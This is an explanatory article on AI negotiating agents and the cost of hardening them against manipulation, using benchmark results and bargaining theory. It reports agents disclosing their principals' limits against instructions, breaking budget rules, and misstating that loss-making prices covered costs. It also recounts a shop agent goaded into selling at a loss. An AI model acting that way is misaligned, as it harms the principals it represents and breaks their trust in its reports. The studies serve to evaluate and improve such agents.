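# Lost agreements and lost surplus when AI negotiators are hardened against manipulation

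## What is lost when an AI negotiator walks away?

An AI negotiator is a program that bargains for a person or a firm. Current ones run on large language models (LLMs), which can read the other side's messages, reply, propose prices and, if the user has authorized it, close the deal. Walmart has used agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, and the Chinese second-hand marketplace Xianyu has an agent that haggles for individual sellers, as Liang and Xu report in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026). In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a week-long trial at the AI company's San Francisco office, its Claude models bought and sold real belongings for 69 employees, who could not step in once bargaining began. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

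A counterpart can exploit an agent with that much freedom by lying to it, rushing it, or coaxing it into revealing its limits. Developers respond with *hardening*, which is any change meant to make an agent harder to exploit. But an agent that refuses bad offers more readily will also tend to refuse some good ones. A single sale shows what is lost when that happens, and who loses it.

### A sale worth 40

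Suppose a buyer would pay up to 100 for a used bicycle and its owner would accept 60 or more. Each sends an agent to negotiate. The person or firm an agent negotiates for is its *principal*, and the negotiator on the other side, human or AI, is its *counterpart*. The 100 and the 60 are *reservation prices*, the worst prices at which each party would still make a deal. A party's reservation price depends on what it would do without a deal. For example, a buyer who can get an equally good bicycle elsewhere for 100 has no reason to pay 101 here.

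Any price between 60 and 100, the *bargaining range*, leaves both sides better off than no deal. At 75 the buyer gains 25 and the seller 15; at 90 the buyer gains 10 and the seller 30. The total gain, or *surplus*, is 40 either way. When only the price is open to negotiation, the surplus always equals the buyer's reservation price minus the seller's, and the price only determines how the two sides split it. Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation describes this kind of haggling as slicing up a pie.

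An *impasse* is a negotiation that ends without a deal. If the buyer's agent turns down 75 to try for 70, and the seller then leaves, the buyer loses the 25 it would have gained and the seller loses 15. An impasse is a *lost deal* when a bargaining range existed, as it did here.

If the buyer's reservation price is instead 50, the range is empty, and a price of 55 would leave each side 5 worse off than no deal. Any agreement here is a *bad deal* for at least one principal, meaning it leaves that principal worse off than no deal. Walking away is the right move and loses no surplus. But an agent cannot see the other side's reservation price. A seller who insists on 105 may have a floor of 105 or may be bluffing with a floor of 60, and the messages can look the same in both cases.

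Experimenters therefore plant some negotiations that ought to fail. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, built a benchmark in which an agent handles refunds, bills and private sales for a simulated principal, and in 10% of the scenarios no acceptable agreement exists. Two crude scripted agents show how the test punishes either extreme. One accepts the first offer, and it made bad deals in 99% of scenarios. The other never concedes; the counterpart walked out on it in 97%, and it succeeded in only 13%, mostly those where no deal was the right result. (The simulated counterpart leaves when, from the fifth turn on, the agent twice running asks for far more than it could ever accept.)

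Some agents have the opposite weakness and fail to walk away. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models buy and sell real products, and gave some buyers a budget below the seller's cost. Weaker buyers, especially the small model Qwen2.5-7B, often kept asking for discounts until the 30-round limit, even after the seller had named a final price.

### Three ways to harden an agent

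Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an agent that needs protection from manipulation. A Claude model ran a small shop in the company's office, and staff goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Even after an upgrade, it believed an employee's unsupported claim that a whole part of the organisation had voted for a particular name for the shop's AI manager. Anthropic suspects that many of the problems arose because the models were trained to be helpful and so did business like a friend who wants to be nice.

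The simplest remedy is a fixed limit, a price that the agent may not cross whatever happens in the conversation. Zhu and colleagues put one into the prompt, the text that instructs a model before it starts: "Only accept the deal if it's within budget; otherwise, reject the offer." Such a limit guards against overpaying, but a model may not follow the instruction. Qwen2.5-7B still broke its budget at a rate of 11.8%, while the six strongest bargainers of the nine stayed below 3%. The AI manager of Anthropic's shop announced a rule against margins under 50%, then approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it. Ordinary software can enforce the limit more firmly by blocking any acceptance beyond it.

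How much an agent needs a limit depends a good deal on the model. In 9,840 negotiations between LLMs, Liang and Xu found that the weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of cases, the middle tier in 0.6% and the flagship models in none. Models seem to be getting less careless about money. However, both experiments used ordinary profit-seeking counterparts, which are an easier test than deliberate manipulators.

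A different kind of protection is to distrust messages, so that the agent treats the counterpart's claims as unproven and reveals little in return. A user might write, "Ignore the seller's claims about costs, deadlines and other buyers unless you can check them, and never state my limit." The main danger here is that the agent reveals the limit. Zhu and colleagues examined cases in which buyers had paid more than the retail price, and found that the seller had often asked for the budget early on. The buyer disclosed it against instructions, the seller raised the price towards that figure, and the buyer accepted. Sellers can make the same mistake. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), sellers running on three small OpenAI models often disclosed their own reservation prices early, although their instructions forbade it.

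Liu measured how much an agent loses by disclosing its principal's limit. A carefully scripted agent captured on average 0.70 of the surplus available to its principal, on a scale where 0 is a deal exactly at the principal's limit and 1 is the best a faithful agent could reach. When Liu added one sentence stating the limit and changed nothing else, the average fell to 0.00. This is close to a worst case, because the simulated counterpart always offers exactly the disclosed limit and holds there, whereas Liu notes that current LLM counterparts often fail to use such knowledge. Still, the 17 openly available models in the same benchmark disclosed the limit in 2% to 80% of their negotiations, so a counterpart that learns to exploit these disclosures would have opportunities to do so.

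Finally, a tough persona changes the agent's manner. One participant in Anthropic's office market gave the instruction "negotiate hard and lowball at first." Researchers often describe such personas in terms from personality psychology. *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) includes one with low agreeableness and high extraversion, which presses the counterpart to concede quickly or opens with an extreme price. The persona is supposed to keep the agent from yielding to several kinds of pressure. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested buyers against three sellers: one that pleaded desperately for a higher price, one that insulted and threatened them, and one that praised its own position and refused nearly every offer.

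A user can combine all of these in one prompt. Anthropic ended its account of the shop by hoping for guardrails that cover such failures without being so restrictive that they limit the model's economic potential, a balance that can partly be calculated.

### The chance of a deal times its worth

If no deal counts as zero, then what a principal can expect from a negotiation is

expected payoff = chance of a deal × average payoff when there is a deal.

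*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to score negotiating agents. Walking away scores zero because the reservation price already accounts for the principal's alternatives, so a payoff measured from that price is a gain over walking away.

The buyer in the bicycle example, where the surplus is 40, can choose between two agents. The milder agent gets an average price of 82 and closes 98% of its negotiations, while the hardened agent gets an average price of 76 and closes 70%.

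| | Milder agent | Hardened agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement rate | 98% | 70% |
| Buyer's gain per deal | 18 | 24 |
| Buyer's expected gain | 17.64 | 16.80 |
| Seller's expected gain | 21.56 | 11.20 |
| Expected total for the pair | 39.20 | 28.00 |

The hardened agent gains a third more per deal than the milder agent, but its principal still ends up slightly worse off because its agreement rate is only five sevenths as high. To break even, it would have needed to gain 25.2 per deal, two fifths more than the milder agent, or to close 73.5% of its negotiations at its actual gain of 24 per deal.

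The pair's total gain falls by 11.2, of which the buyer loses only 0.84 and the seller loses 10.36. A buyer who looks only at their own results would hardly notice the loss, and one who looks only at the prices of completed deals would think the hardened agent had done better. If the hardened agent had closed 75% instead, the buyer's expected gain would be 18, slightly more than with the milder agent, but the pair's total would be 30 rather than 39.2. Hardening can therefore benefit the principal who orders it while wasting a good part of what the two sides could have gained together, so whether it is a mistake depends on whose gains one counts.

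In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o-mini behaved somewhat like a hardened agent when selling. It earned the highest profit rate on the deals it completed, but it completed few, and its total profit was well below that of the leading sellers. GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models closed more deals at thin margins and also earned less than the leaders. The most profitable sellers, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, balanced margin against the number of deals and made 13.3 and 12 times GPT-3.5's total profit, respectively. These models are now old, but total profit still depends on both the margin and the number of deals.

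One of the five budgets in that experiment was 20% below the seller's cost, so a seller was right to close no deals at that budget. Including those negotiations in the agreement rate would make an agent that rightly leaves look like one that loses deals, and make an agent that signs anything look excellent. Zhang and colleagues therefore report agreement separately for negotiations with and without a bargaining range. Below, "agreement rate" means the share of negotiations with a bargaining range that ended in a deal, unless the text says otherwise.

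### Never, late, or on poor terms

An agreement rate captures only deals that never happen. Two sides can also lose surplus while reaching agreement every time.

Negotiators can also lose value by agreeing late. If each further round of haggling reduces the remaining value by a tenth, because the bicycle being sold stands unused or somebody has to pay for the computing, a deal worth 40 in the first round is worth 32.4 in the third. A hard opening offer can cause this loss even when it prevents no deals.

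The agents can also agree on poor terms, though only when they are negotiating over more than price. Suppose the buyer would pay 15 extra to have the bicycle delivered this week, and delivery would cost the seller 5. With delivery, the surplus is 50. If the agents settle at 80 and never mention delivery, each side gains 20, whereas a price of 90 with delivery would have given each side 25. Neither agent has exploited the other, but both principals are worse off than they needed to be. An agent instructed to reveal nothing about its principal's wishes may well make this sort of deal.

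Liang and Xu's experiment makes it possible to separate these losses. A buyer with private knowledge of demand bargained with a seller over a quantity and a payment. The agents agreed in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the greatest possible surplus, before accounting for delay. Failed negotiations can explain only about one percentage point of the missing 4.6, unless they were unusually valuable, so most of the rest must come from agreements on the wrong quantity. Delay did far more damage. The agents took 2.98 rounds on average, against 1.25 for ideally rational bargainers, which reduced the surplus by between 21% and 34% of the maximum, depending on how fast value decayed each round. Liang and Xu treat that decay as a stress test, not an estimate of the real loss from a few more rounds between computers, so the exact share should not carry much weight. Still, a count of agreements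 alone would have put the loss at 1.1% and missed the effects of both delay and wrong quantities.

Taking more rounds did not always lead to a worse result. The flagship models took more rounds than the weakest tier (3.25 against 2.75) and captured more of the surplus (98.9% against 91.0%), which is consistent with rejecting early proposals and searching for better ones.

The loss from poor terms is harder to see because the parties still reach an agreement. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, studied bargaining over several attributes at once and found that LLM agents could accurately infer what the other side cared about but made little use of it. The final agreements reflected the opening offers far more than what either side valued. Requiring the agents to spell out a trade before each offer did not make the agreements more efficient.

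## How often do AI negotiators miss good deals before they are hardened?

An agent that already misses a third of its good deals has fewer left to lose from hardening than one that closes nearly all of them, so the harm from hardening depends on this baseline. The baseline is hard to measure because, when two LLMs fail to reach a deal, an observer who sees only their messages cannot tell whether any price would have suited both sides, or which agent was responsible for the failure.

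### A counterpart with known limits

Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing one of the two negotiators with a scripted program. In their benchmark, TERMS-Bench, an LLM negotiates a single price, as buyer or seller, with a program that has a reservation price, a degree of urgency and a stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive), none of which the LLM can see. A second language model puts the program's moves into words but doesn't affect its prices or decisions. Every agent faces the same negotiations with the same random draws, so differences in results come from the agents.

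The script never accepts a price worse than its reservation price. For any other price, it accepts with a probability of roughly

σ(a × how good the price is + b × urgency − c × time left + the agent's recent conduct),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and a, b and c are fixed weights. The last term reflects how fast the agent has been conceding and how rigidly it has held its price. If the script makes a counter-offer instead, it typically moves part of the way from its last price towards its reservation price, and it never moves back. After a grace period it may walk out, but only when the agent's current offer is one it could not profitably take.

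A human seller might leave because a buyer is rude or slow, or because another buyer has offered cash. The script doesn't leave for these reasons, so the agents probably reach agreement with it more often than they would with people.

Each agent plays 1,800 negotiations, divided into three groups of 600. In the first group, the two reservation prices overlap. In the second, they overlap and the counterpart is under more time pressure than usual. In the third, no price is acceptable to both sides. The scripted counterpart has six versions, each used in 100 negotiations per group. The versions differ in how strongly they react to the agent's concessions and in whether their tone reveals their stance, and one bargains hard throughout.

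The benchmark records separate agreement rates for negotiations with and without a bargaining range. It also records the agent's share of the surplus, counting an impasse as zero. As in the bicycle example, that share is the agreement rate multiplied by the average share when there is a deal.

### Near-full agreement at very different prices

Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models. Twelve were among the strongest available in spring 2026, and the other, GPT-4o-mini, was a small OpenAI model from 2024 that served as a weaker reference. The results for six of the 13 models show the pattern.

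| Model | Agreement rate | Agent's share when there is a deal | Agent's share overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.699 | 0.694 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.721 | 0.686 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.611 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0.535 | 0.531 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.523 | 0.522 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.363 | 0.189 |

The 12 stronger models agreed in 95.1% to 99.9% of the negotiations where a deal was possible, with an average of 98.5%, or about one lost deal in 70. All 13 models together also played 7,800 negotiations in which no acceptable price existed, and the reported rates imply that they closed only one of those, by Qwen3.6-Plus. The high agreement rates therefore don't come from accepting every offer. GLM-5.1, Grok 4.20 and Qwen3.6-Plus each broke a basic rule, such as the one against offering a price beyond their own limit, in 1% to 2% of their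 negotiations.

The models differed much more in the prices they negotiated. Across the 12 models, the agent's overall share of the surplus ranged from 0.52 to 0.69. In a completed deal, the counterpart got whatever the agent did not, so a low share here mostly means that the agent conceded more, not that surplus was wasted. For example, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro wasted almost none of the surplus but gave nearly half of it to the counterpart.

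GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.AI, was the closest to what one would expect of a hardened agent, although nobody had hardened it. Of the 12 agents, it got the best prices and lost the most deals. Its overall share of the surplus was slightly below that of Claude Opus 4.6, by less than the margin of error. Its counterparts did noticeably worse than Claude's. Subtracting each agent's overall share from its agreement rate leaves the counterparts 0.265 of the surplus against GLM-5.1 and 0.299 against Claude. As with the bicycle, the other side bore most of the loss from the failed deals.

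GPT-4o-mini missed almost half of its good deals, and a lack of information about the counterpart explains little of this. It earned little more even when Zhang and colleagues gave it the counterpart's true reservation price, urgency and stance. They attribute 98% of its shortfall against an ideal bargainer to a failure to act well on the information it had. GPT-4o-mini also closed few deals as a seller in earlier experiments by Zhu and colleagues.

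In a further test, Zhang and colleagues made the agent a merchant who had to work out its own profit from the resale value, delivery cost and overheads. GPT-4o-mini walked away from 66% of the 192 scenarios, in some cases rightly, yet 32.6% of the deals it closed lost money. It missed 80% of the available profit, compared with 29% for Claude Opus 4.6. An agent that judges value poorly can therefore both miss good deals and accept bad ones, and making it more reluctant in general would reduce the bad deals only by making it miss more good ones.

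These figures are favorable to the models in one respect, since Zhang and colleagues ran each at its highest reasoning setting where it had one. A firm that handles thousands of small purchases may well choose something cheaper. But the ranking held up when they replaced the invented prices with price histories for 831 Amazon products. In that test, the bargaining range was about a tenth as wide relative to the range of permitted prices, and none of the 11 models retested closed a deal that should have failed.

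### When both sides are language models

A script that keeps moving its offers towards its limit is easy to agree with, but Liang and Xu found that two LLMs also rarely fail to agree, even though each holds out for more. The core of their experiment was 2,160 negotiations in which one of nine models bargained with a copy of itself, and 98.9% ended in agreement. The seller could make the product for 30 a unit, the buyer could resell it for 60, and both earned nothing without a deal. Since there was always a price that would benefit both sides, all 24 failures were lost deals.

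The rates for each tier imply that the three weakest models accounted for 23 of the 24 failures, the middle tier for one and the flagship models for none. Flagship models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba also reached agreement in all 1,440 further negotiations in which they were paired with each other, as did GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini in all 480 of theirs.

GPT-4o-mini was again one of the weakest three. Even if all 23 failures in its tier had been its own, it would have reached agreement in 90% of its 240 negotiations, compared with 52.2% in TERMS-Bench. An agreement rate depends on the counterpart and the instructions as well as the agent, so measuring the losses from hardening requires a comparison in which only the hardening changes.

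Failed negotiations also accounted for a small part of the lost surplus. Before any charge for delay, the agents missed 4.56% of the greatest possible surplus. Liang and Xu attribute 2.89 percentage points of this to agreements on poor terms, 1.11 to failed negotiations and 0.56 to contracts that lost money for one side. For the flagship models, the whole loss came from poor terms.

Delay looks far more expensive, at 21% to 34% of the maximum surplus, but this figure depends on an assumption. Liang and Xu multiplied each party's profit by a discount factor for every round after the first:

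value to a party = profit × δ^(round − 1).

A profit of 100 agreed in the third round counts as 81 when δ is 0.9, but only 16 when δ is 0.4, the lowest value tested. The agents took more than twice as many rounds as ideally rational bargainers would, so a low δ sharply reduces the value of their deals.

But a round between two LLMs takes seconds, so a firm's actual loss from delay depends on how long people take to review and approve the contract and how soon the firm needs the goods. Liang and Xu include a discount factor because their benchmark theory requires one to predict how the parties will divide the surplus, so they treat the discounted results only as a stress test.

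The choice of δ can reverse the ranking of models. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Google's older Gemini-2.5-Flash both captured 98.7% of the surplus before discounting. After discounting, Qwen3-Max, which took 3.75 rounds, captured 50.8%, while Gemini, which took 2.45, captured 79.3%. When Liang and Xu removed discounting from both the instructions and the payoffs, the agents took 4.02 rounds instead of 3.39 and captured about as much surplus as before. The patience written into the prompt also affects who gets the better price, so a principal can adjust it for that purpose. For agents that bargain in seconds, the loss before discounting, which is under 5%, is usually the more realistic starting point.

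### Contracts that lose money

If ordinary agents agree so reliably, the reason to harden them has to be that they accept deals they should refuse. Some of the best evidence for hardening comes from Liang and Xu, whose weakest tier accepted a loss-making contract in 19.2% of cases, although the prompt told both agents not to.

The rate varied widely within the tier, from 36.2% for GPT-4o-mini and 20.0% for Qwen2.5-14B to 2.9% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. Of the three, only Gemini can reason at length before it answers, as all the models in the higher tiers can. Liang and Xu suspect that this ability matters more than the tier. They do not claim to have separated the two explanations, because the two models without this ability are also the oldest in the sample.

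The 138 loss-making contracts involved no trickery. In 109 of them the buyer paid more than it could expect to earn from the goods, and in the other 29 the seller charged less than its costs. One buyer proposed to pay 2,400 for 40 units, reasoning that this "allows for a small profit margin that meets my requirements," although its expected revenue was about 2,161. One seller asked 900 for 45 units that cost 1,350 to make, and assured the buyer that the price covered its costs. Buyers probably erred more often because they have to estimate sales under uncertain demand, while sellers only have to multiply unit cost by quantity.

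These are arithmetic mistakes, and Liang and Xu recommend fixing them with a program that checks each contract's profit before the agent can accept it. If the program has the right figures, it blocks bad deals without blocking good ones. Making the agent tougher or more distrustful of its counterpart would do little to help if it has miscalculated its own costs.

The loss-making contracts therefore justify one kind of hardening, a limit enforced by software, mainly for weaker models. They are weak evidence of how often a capable agent would accept a bad deal when someone deliberately tries to manipulate it.

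### Accommodating by default

A second reason to want a firmer agent is that an agent may stay within its limit and still settle for too little. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, compared 216 people with two LLMs and a purpose-built statistical program in a trading game. Three players start with ten chips of each colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, while each player has a private value, between 10 cents and a dollar, for every other colour. A player who values blue chips at 20 cents can sell them to one who values them at 90, and both gain. The players make nine proposals in all. People played only with people, and each LLM played only with copies of itself.

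In the version with three colours, groups of GPT-4o agents collected 62% of the possible gains and groups of people 59%, but they bargained differently. People tended to ask for about as many chips as they offered, while the LLMs often offered more than they asked for, sometimes five chips for one. Many of the LLMs' proposals would have earned them little or even cost them money, and other LLMs usually accepted. The LLMs also traded away chips early and then lacked the chips they needed to take better offers later.

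The statistical agents estimated what the other players' chips were worth from the trades those players had accepted or refused, then asked for as much as they thought they could get. The other players frequently rejected these proposals, but the statistical agents still collected 74% to 80% of the possible gains, the most of any group.

A rejected proposal need not mean a lost deal. For these players, it used up one turn out of nine, and then somebody made another proposal. The statistical agents demanded a lot in their own proposals but accepted every offer that left them better off, whereas many forms of hardening also make an agent stricter about what it accepts. The result may not carry over to ordinary haggling, because the program had the exact rules of the game, it played against copies that took any profitable trade, and nobody could leave in annoyance.

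The two LLMs in that study, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024. *SidConArena* (Feng, Chen and He, 2026) reports similar behaviour in a group that included newer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The agents played a version of the board game Sidereal Confluence, in which players trade resources, turn them into more valuable ones and bid for long-term assets. Feng and colleagues read the transcripts and found the agents polite and passive. In one example, an agent held a scarce token that several others wanted, and it took the first reasonable offer without countering or inviting a rival bid. They did not count how often this happened.

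Some of the poor trades in that game evidently came more from misjudging what things were worth than from politeness. GPT-4o-mini gave resources with a listed value of 3 for a ship with a listed value of 1, and judged the deal highly favourable. Qwen-Plus, by contrast, asked for goods worth 5.5 in return for one ship and considered the trade fair. An ordinary agent can therefore ask for too much as well as give away too much.

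This fits the spread of prices in TERMS-Bench. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro compromised quickly when a deal was viable and still refused every deal that was not. Models of this kind accommodate by giving away surplus inside the bargaining range, and a stricter limit at the edge of the range would not by itself change that. It is unclear how common the habit is among the newest models. The best of them took about 70% of the surplus from the scripted counterpart, which is not especially accommodating, although an ideal bargainer would have taken more. No model earned over 77% of what Zhang and colleagues' reference strategy could.

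### Impasses that are reading errors

When agreement rates are this high, even rare recording errors matter. LLMs negotiate in ordinary language, and a program or another LLM then reads the conversation to decide whether it ended in a deal. If an agent writes "That works, let's do 75" but leaves the "accept" field blank, the software may wait for an acceptance until the rounds run out and then record an impasse. At a true agreement rate of 99%, one such error in every hundred negotiations doubles the apparent number of lost deals.

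Liang and Xu took unusual care in determining whether each negotiation ended in a deal. One LLM extracted the terms of each contract, and a simple backup program searched the messages when the LLM returned nothing usable. The backup recovered two deals. Counting those as impasses would have raised the number of failures in the core experiment by a twelfth, from 24 to 26. Liang and Xu then had a model from a different company reread 300 negotiations, including all 24 failures. It agreed with the first reading every time about whether there had been a deal, but not always about the price. In four contracts, GPT-4o-mini had entered the price of one unit where the form asked for the total, which made the sale price look far too low until Liang and Xu corrected it.

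TERMS-Bench avoids most of the problem by having the agent choose "offer", "accept" or "reject" in a fixed format, separately from its message. But a fixed format can cause other failures when a model cannot follow it. Qian and colleagues also tried two newer models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, but left them out because they could not reliably propose valid trades. If these models had been included, the game might have recorded their failure to follow the format as unwillingness to trade.

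Hardening an agent with a tough persona changes how it writes, and a parser may miss a grudging acceptance such as "Fine. 75, and not a penny more" more often than a cheerful one. If a tough agent closes three percentage points fewer deals, experimenters should read the failed conversations before attributing the difference to toughness.

### How far agreement can fall, and what might pay for it

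A capable agent that closes 98.5% of its good deals can raise its agreement rate by at most 1.5 percentage points, but the rate could fall much further. Hardening can therefore do little to benefit the two sides jointly by producing more deals, and any effect on agreement will almost certainly be negative. Only a model like GPT-4o-mini in TERMS-Bench has much room to improve, and it seems a poor candidate for hardening because it already refuses half of its good deals and would become more suspicious.

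The principal, considered alone, has more to gain from hardening because its price can improve. If hardening raised Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro's share of the surplus in completed deals from 0.523 to the 0.699 that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved, its principal would break even at an agreement rate of 74.7%, since 0.747 × 0.699 is again 0.522. The principal could lose a quarter of its deals without being worse off, but the two sides' combined surplus would fall by a quarter. Claude's principal could lose fewer deals. If hardening raised Claude's share from 0.699 to 0.75, its principal would be worse off at any agreement rate below 92.5%.

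But Claude got its 0.699 while closing 99.3% of its deals, so an agent can get a better price without losing many agreements. A principal whose agent gives too much away might do better to replace it with a stronger bargainer than to make it refuse more offers.

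## Why do firm limits and hard offers lose deals that both sides want?

Two negotiators can lose a good deal when neither knows the other's reservation price and one of them turns down acceptable prices in the hope of a better one. This can happen without anger, error or bad faith on either side. A few simple models show how many deals are lost this way and which ones.

### The best final offer

Suppose a buyer values a good at 1 and can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. The seller's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the seller knows it. Whatever the cost, a deal at a price between that cost and 1 would benefit both sides.

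If the buyer offers a price p, a seller whose cost is below p accepts, which happens with probability p. The buyer then gains 1 − p, so

buyer's expected payoff = p × (1 − p).

The buyer's expected profit is highest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. The buyer's best offer therefore loses half of all deals, those where the seller's cost is above 0.5. These deals are worth 0.25 on average, compared with 0.75 for those that go through, so the offer loses 25% of the total surplus.

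| Offer | Deals lost | Surplus lost | Buyer's expected gain | Seller's expected gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 60% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.6 | 40% | 16% | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0.50 |

The buyer in the bicycle example would pay up to 100 and knows only that the owner's floor lies somewhere between 0 and 100. An offer of 100 would save every deal but leave the buyer with no gain. Given what the buyer knows, its best offer is 50. The owner's floor is 60, so the owner refuses, and a surplus of 40 is lost.

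The offers of 0.4 and 0.6 are worth the same to the buyer, but the lower one wastes more than twice as much surplus. A firm that adjusts its agent only for its own profit would have no reason to prefer either. A buyer near its best offer loses very little by offering slightly more, while the seller gains a good deal.

The calculation also depends on the offer being final. Once a seller has refused 0.5, the buyer knows that the cost is above 0.5 and would now do best to offer 0.75. But even a seller with a cost of 0.4 will refuse the first offer if it expects the second, because waiting raises its gain from 0.1 to 0.35. The buyer can get a price of 0.5 only if the seller believes that no better offer will follow. A software limit that the agent cannot override can make that believable. So a principal may want a firm limit for bargaining power as well as for protection, and a limit set for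 bargaining power is stricter than the principal's real reservation price.

### How a safety margin loses deals

A *safety margin* is the gap between a principal's true reservation price and the stricter limit its agent acts on. A buyer who would pay 100 but tells the agent never to go above 90 has added a margin of 10. A seller can add one by setting a floor above its true minimum.

Now suppose the buyer's value and the seller's cost are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Without margins, a deal is possible whenever the value exceeds the cost. If the two sides' margins add up to m, the value must exceed the cost by at least m.

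On a square with the cost along one side and the value along the other, the pairs that could trade fill a triangle whose two short sides have length 1. The margins shrink it to a triangle of the same shape with sides of length 1 − m, so

share of feasible deals kept = (1 − m)².

The surplus of a deal equals its gap, g. Among the pairs that could trade, small gaps are more common than large ones: their density is 2(1 − g), and the average gap is one third. Adding up the gaps from m to 1 and dividing by that average gives

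share of surplus kept = 3 × ∫ 2g(1 − g) dg, from m to 1, = 1 − 3m² + 2m³.

| Combined margin m | Feasible deals kept | Surplus kept | Average surplus of a lost deal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 81% | 97.2% | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 56.3% | 84.4% | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 0.22 |

A combined margin of 0.1 loses 19% of the deals but only 2.8% of the surplus. The lost deals are the least valuable ones, because the margin stops only deals with a gap below 0.1, and the gap is what the deal is worth. If an agent lost 19% of its deals at random, it would lose 19% of the surplus too. A drop in the agreement rate is therefore a poor measure of the lost surplus unless one knows which deals disappeared.

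The loss grows quickly as margins add up. If only the buyer has a margin of 0.1, 2.8% of the surplus is lost, and adding a margin of 0.1 for the seller raises the loss to 10.4%.

These figures favor margins because they assume that every pair with enough room between its limits reaches a deal, and that some deals are very valuable. If the gap between limits is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2, a margin of 0.1 loses half the deals and a quarter of the surplus. The Amazon price histories that Zhang and colleagues used show that thin bargaining ranges are realistic. A margin of "10% below the budget" can be harmless for one product and stop most deals for another.

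A principal can still have good reason to add a margin. Suppose a program sets the price halfway between the limits that the two agents enter, and the seller enters its true cost. A buyer who adds a fixed margin then pays half that margin less in every deal that still goes through. The buyer's best fixed margin is 0.2, which raises its expected gain by 28%. The seller's expected gain falls by 49%, and their combined gain falls by 10.4%.

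### When both sides shade their prices

A seller who expects the buyer to do this will protect itself in the same way. Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, worked out the result if both sides are rational. In their model, the buyer and seller each submit a sealed price. They trade at the average of the two prices if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, and otherwise they do not trade.

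When value and cost are again equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the two sides are in equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing its own strategy alone, if

buyer's bid = ⅔ × value + 1/12

seller's ask = ⅔ × cost + 1/4.

The buyer's formula comes from weighing two effects of a slightly higher bid. The seller's asks are spread evenly between 1/4 and 11/12. Raising the bid by a small amount wins some extra deals, each worth value − bid, but it also raises the price of every deal the buyer would have won anyway by half that amount. The effects balance when

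value − bid = ½ × (bid − 1/4),

and solving for the bid gives the formula above. The seller's formula follows from the same reasoning.

On a scale of 0 to 100, a buyer who values the bicycle at 100 bids 75. An owner with a floor of 60 asks 65, and they trade at 70. An owner with a floor of 80 asks about 78.3, which exceeds the bid, so they lose a deal worth 20 in surplus. Under the two formulas, trade happens only when the buyer's value exceeds the owner's cost by at least 25 points, or a quarter of the scale. As the m = 0.25 row of the table shows, self-interested pricing alone loses 43.75% of the feasible deals and 15.6% of the surplus. By symmetry, each side expects 15.6% less than if both had submitted their true reservation prices. But if one side submitted its true price, the other would still gain by shading.

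The buyer's margin here depends on how much the buyer values the good. A buyer who values it at 1 bids 0.75, while one who values it at 0.25 bids the full 0.25. An agent that follows a blanket rule such as "always stay 20% under the limit" loses deals in which its principal had little to gain from a lower price.

People seem to bargain roughly like this. *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* found that participants in eight experiments captured a large part of the possible gains and that their behavior qualitatively matched the straight-line strategies. *Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* (1998) reported that individual bids and asks in two further experiments, each with 50 rounds of bargaining, agreed well with Chatterjee and Samuelson's solution.

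But the same game has many other equilibria. *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) describes two infinite families of them, with efficiency ranging from zero to the best that self-interested traders can achieve. In the worst case, the buyer always bids 0 and the seller always asks 1. These commitments are incompatible, but neither side can gain by changing its own alone. A margin of 1/4 is therefore a good result for two self-interested bargainers.

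### Why no set of rules saves every deal

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that under fairly general conditions nothing can remove this loss, including better rules or a better-trained agent.

Their theorem concerns one buyer, one seller and one indivisible object. Each side knows its own value for the object and treats the other's as a random quantity, independent of its own. The two ranges of possible values overlap, and every value within each range has positive probability density. Both sides are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average gain. Either side may refuse to take part if it expects to lose, and no outsider contributes money. Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure has an equilibrium in which the two sides trade exactly when the buyer's value is higher than the seller's.

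The proof covers every possible procedure at once. A mediator could replace any procedure by asking both sides for their true values and then playing their equilibrium strategies for them. If a side could gain by lying to the mediator, it could also have gained by changing its strategy in the original procedure, which an equilibrium rules out. So it is enough to check whether a mediator could arrange every worthwhile trade while giving neither side a reason to lie.

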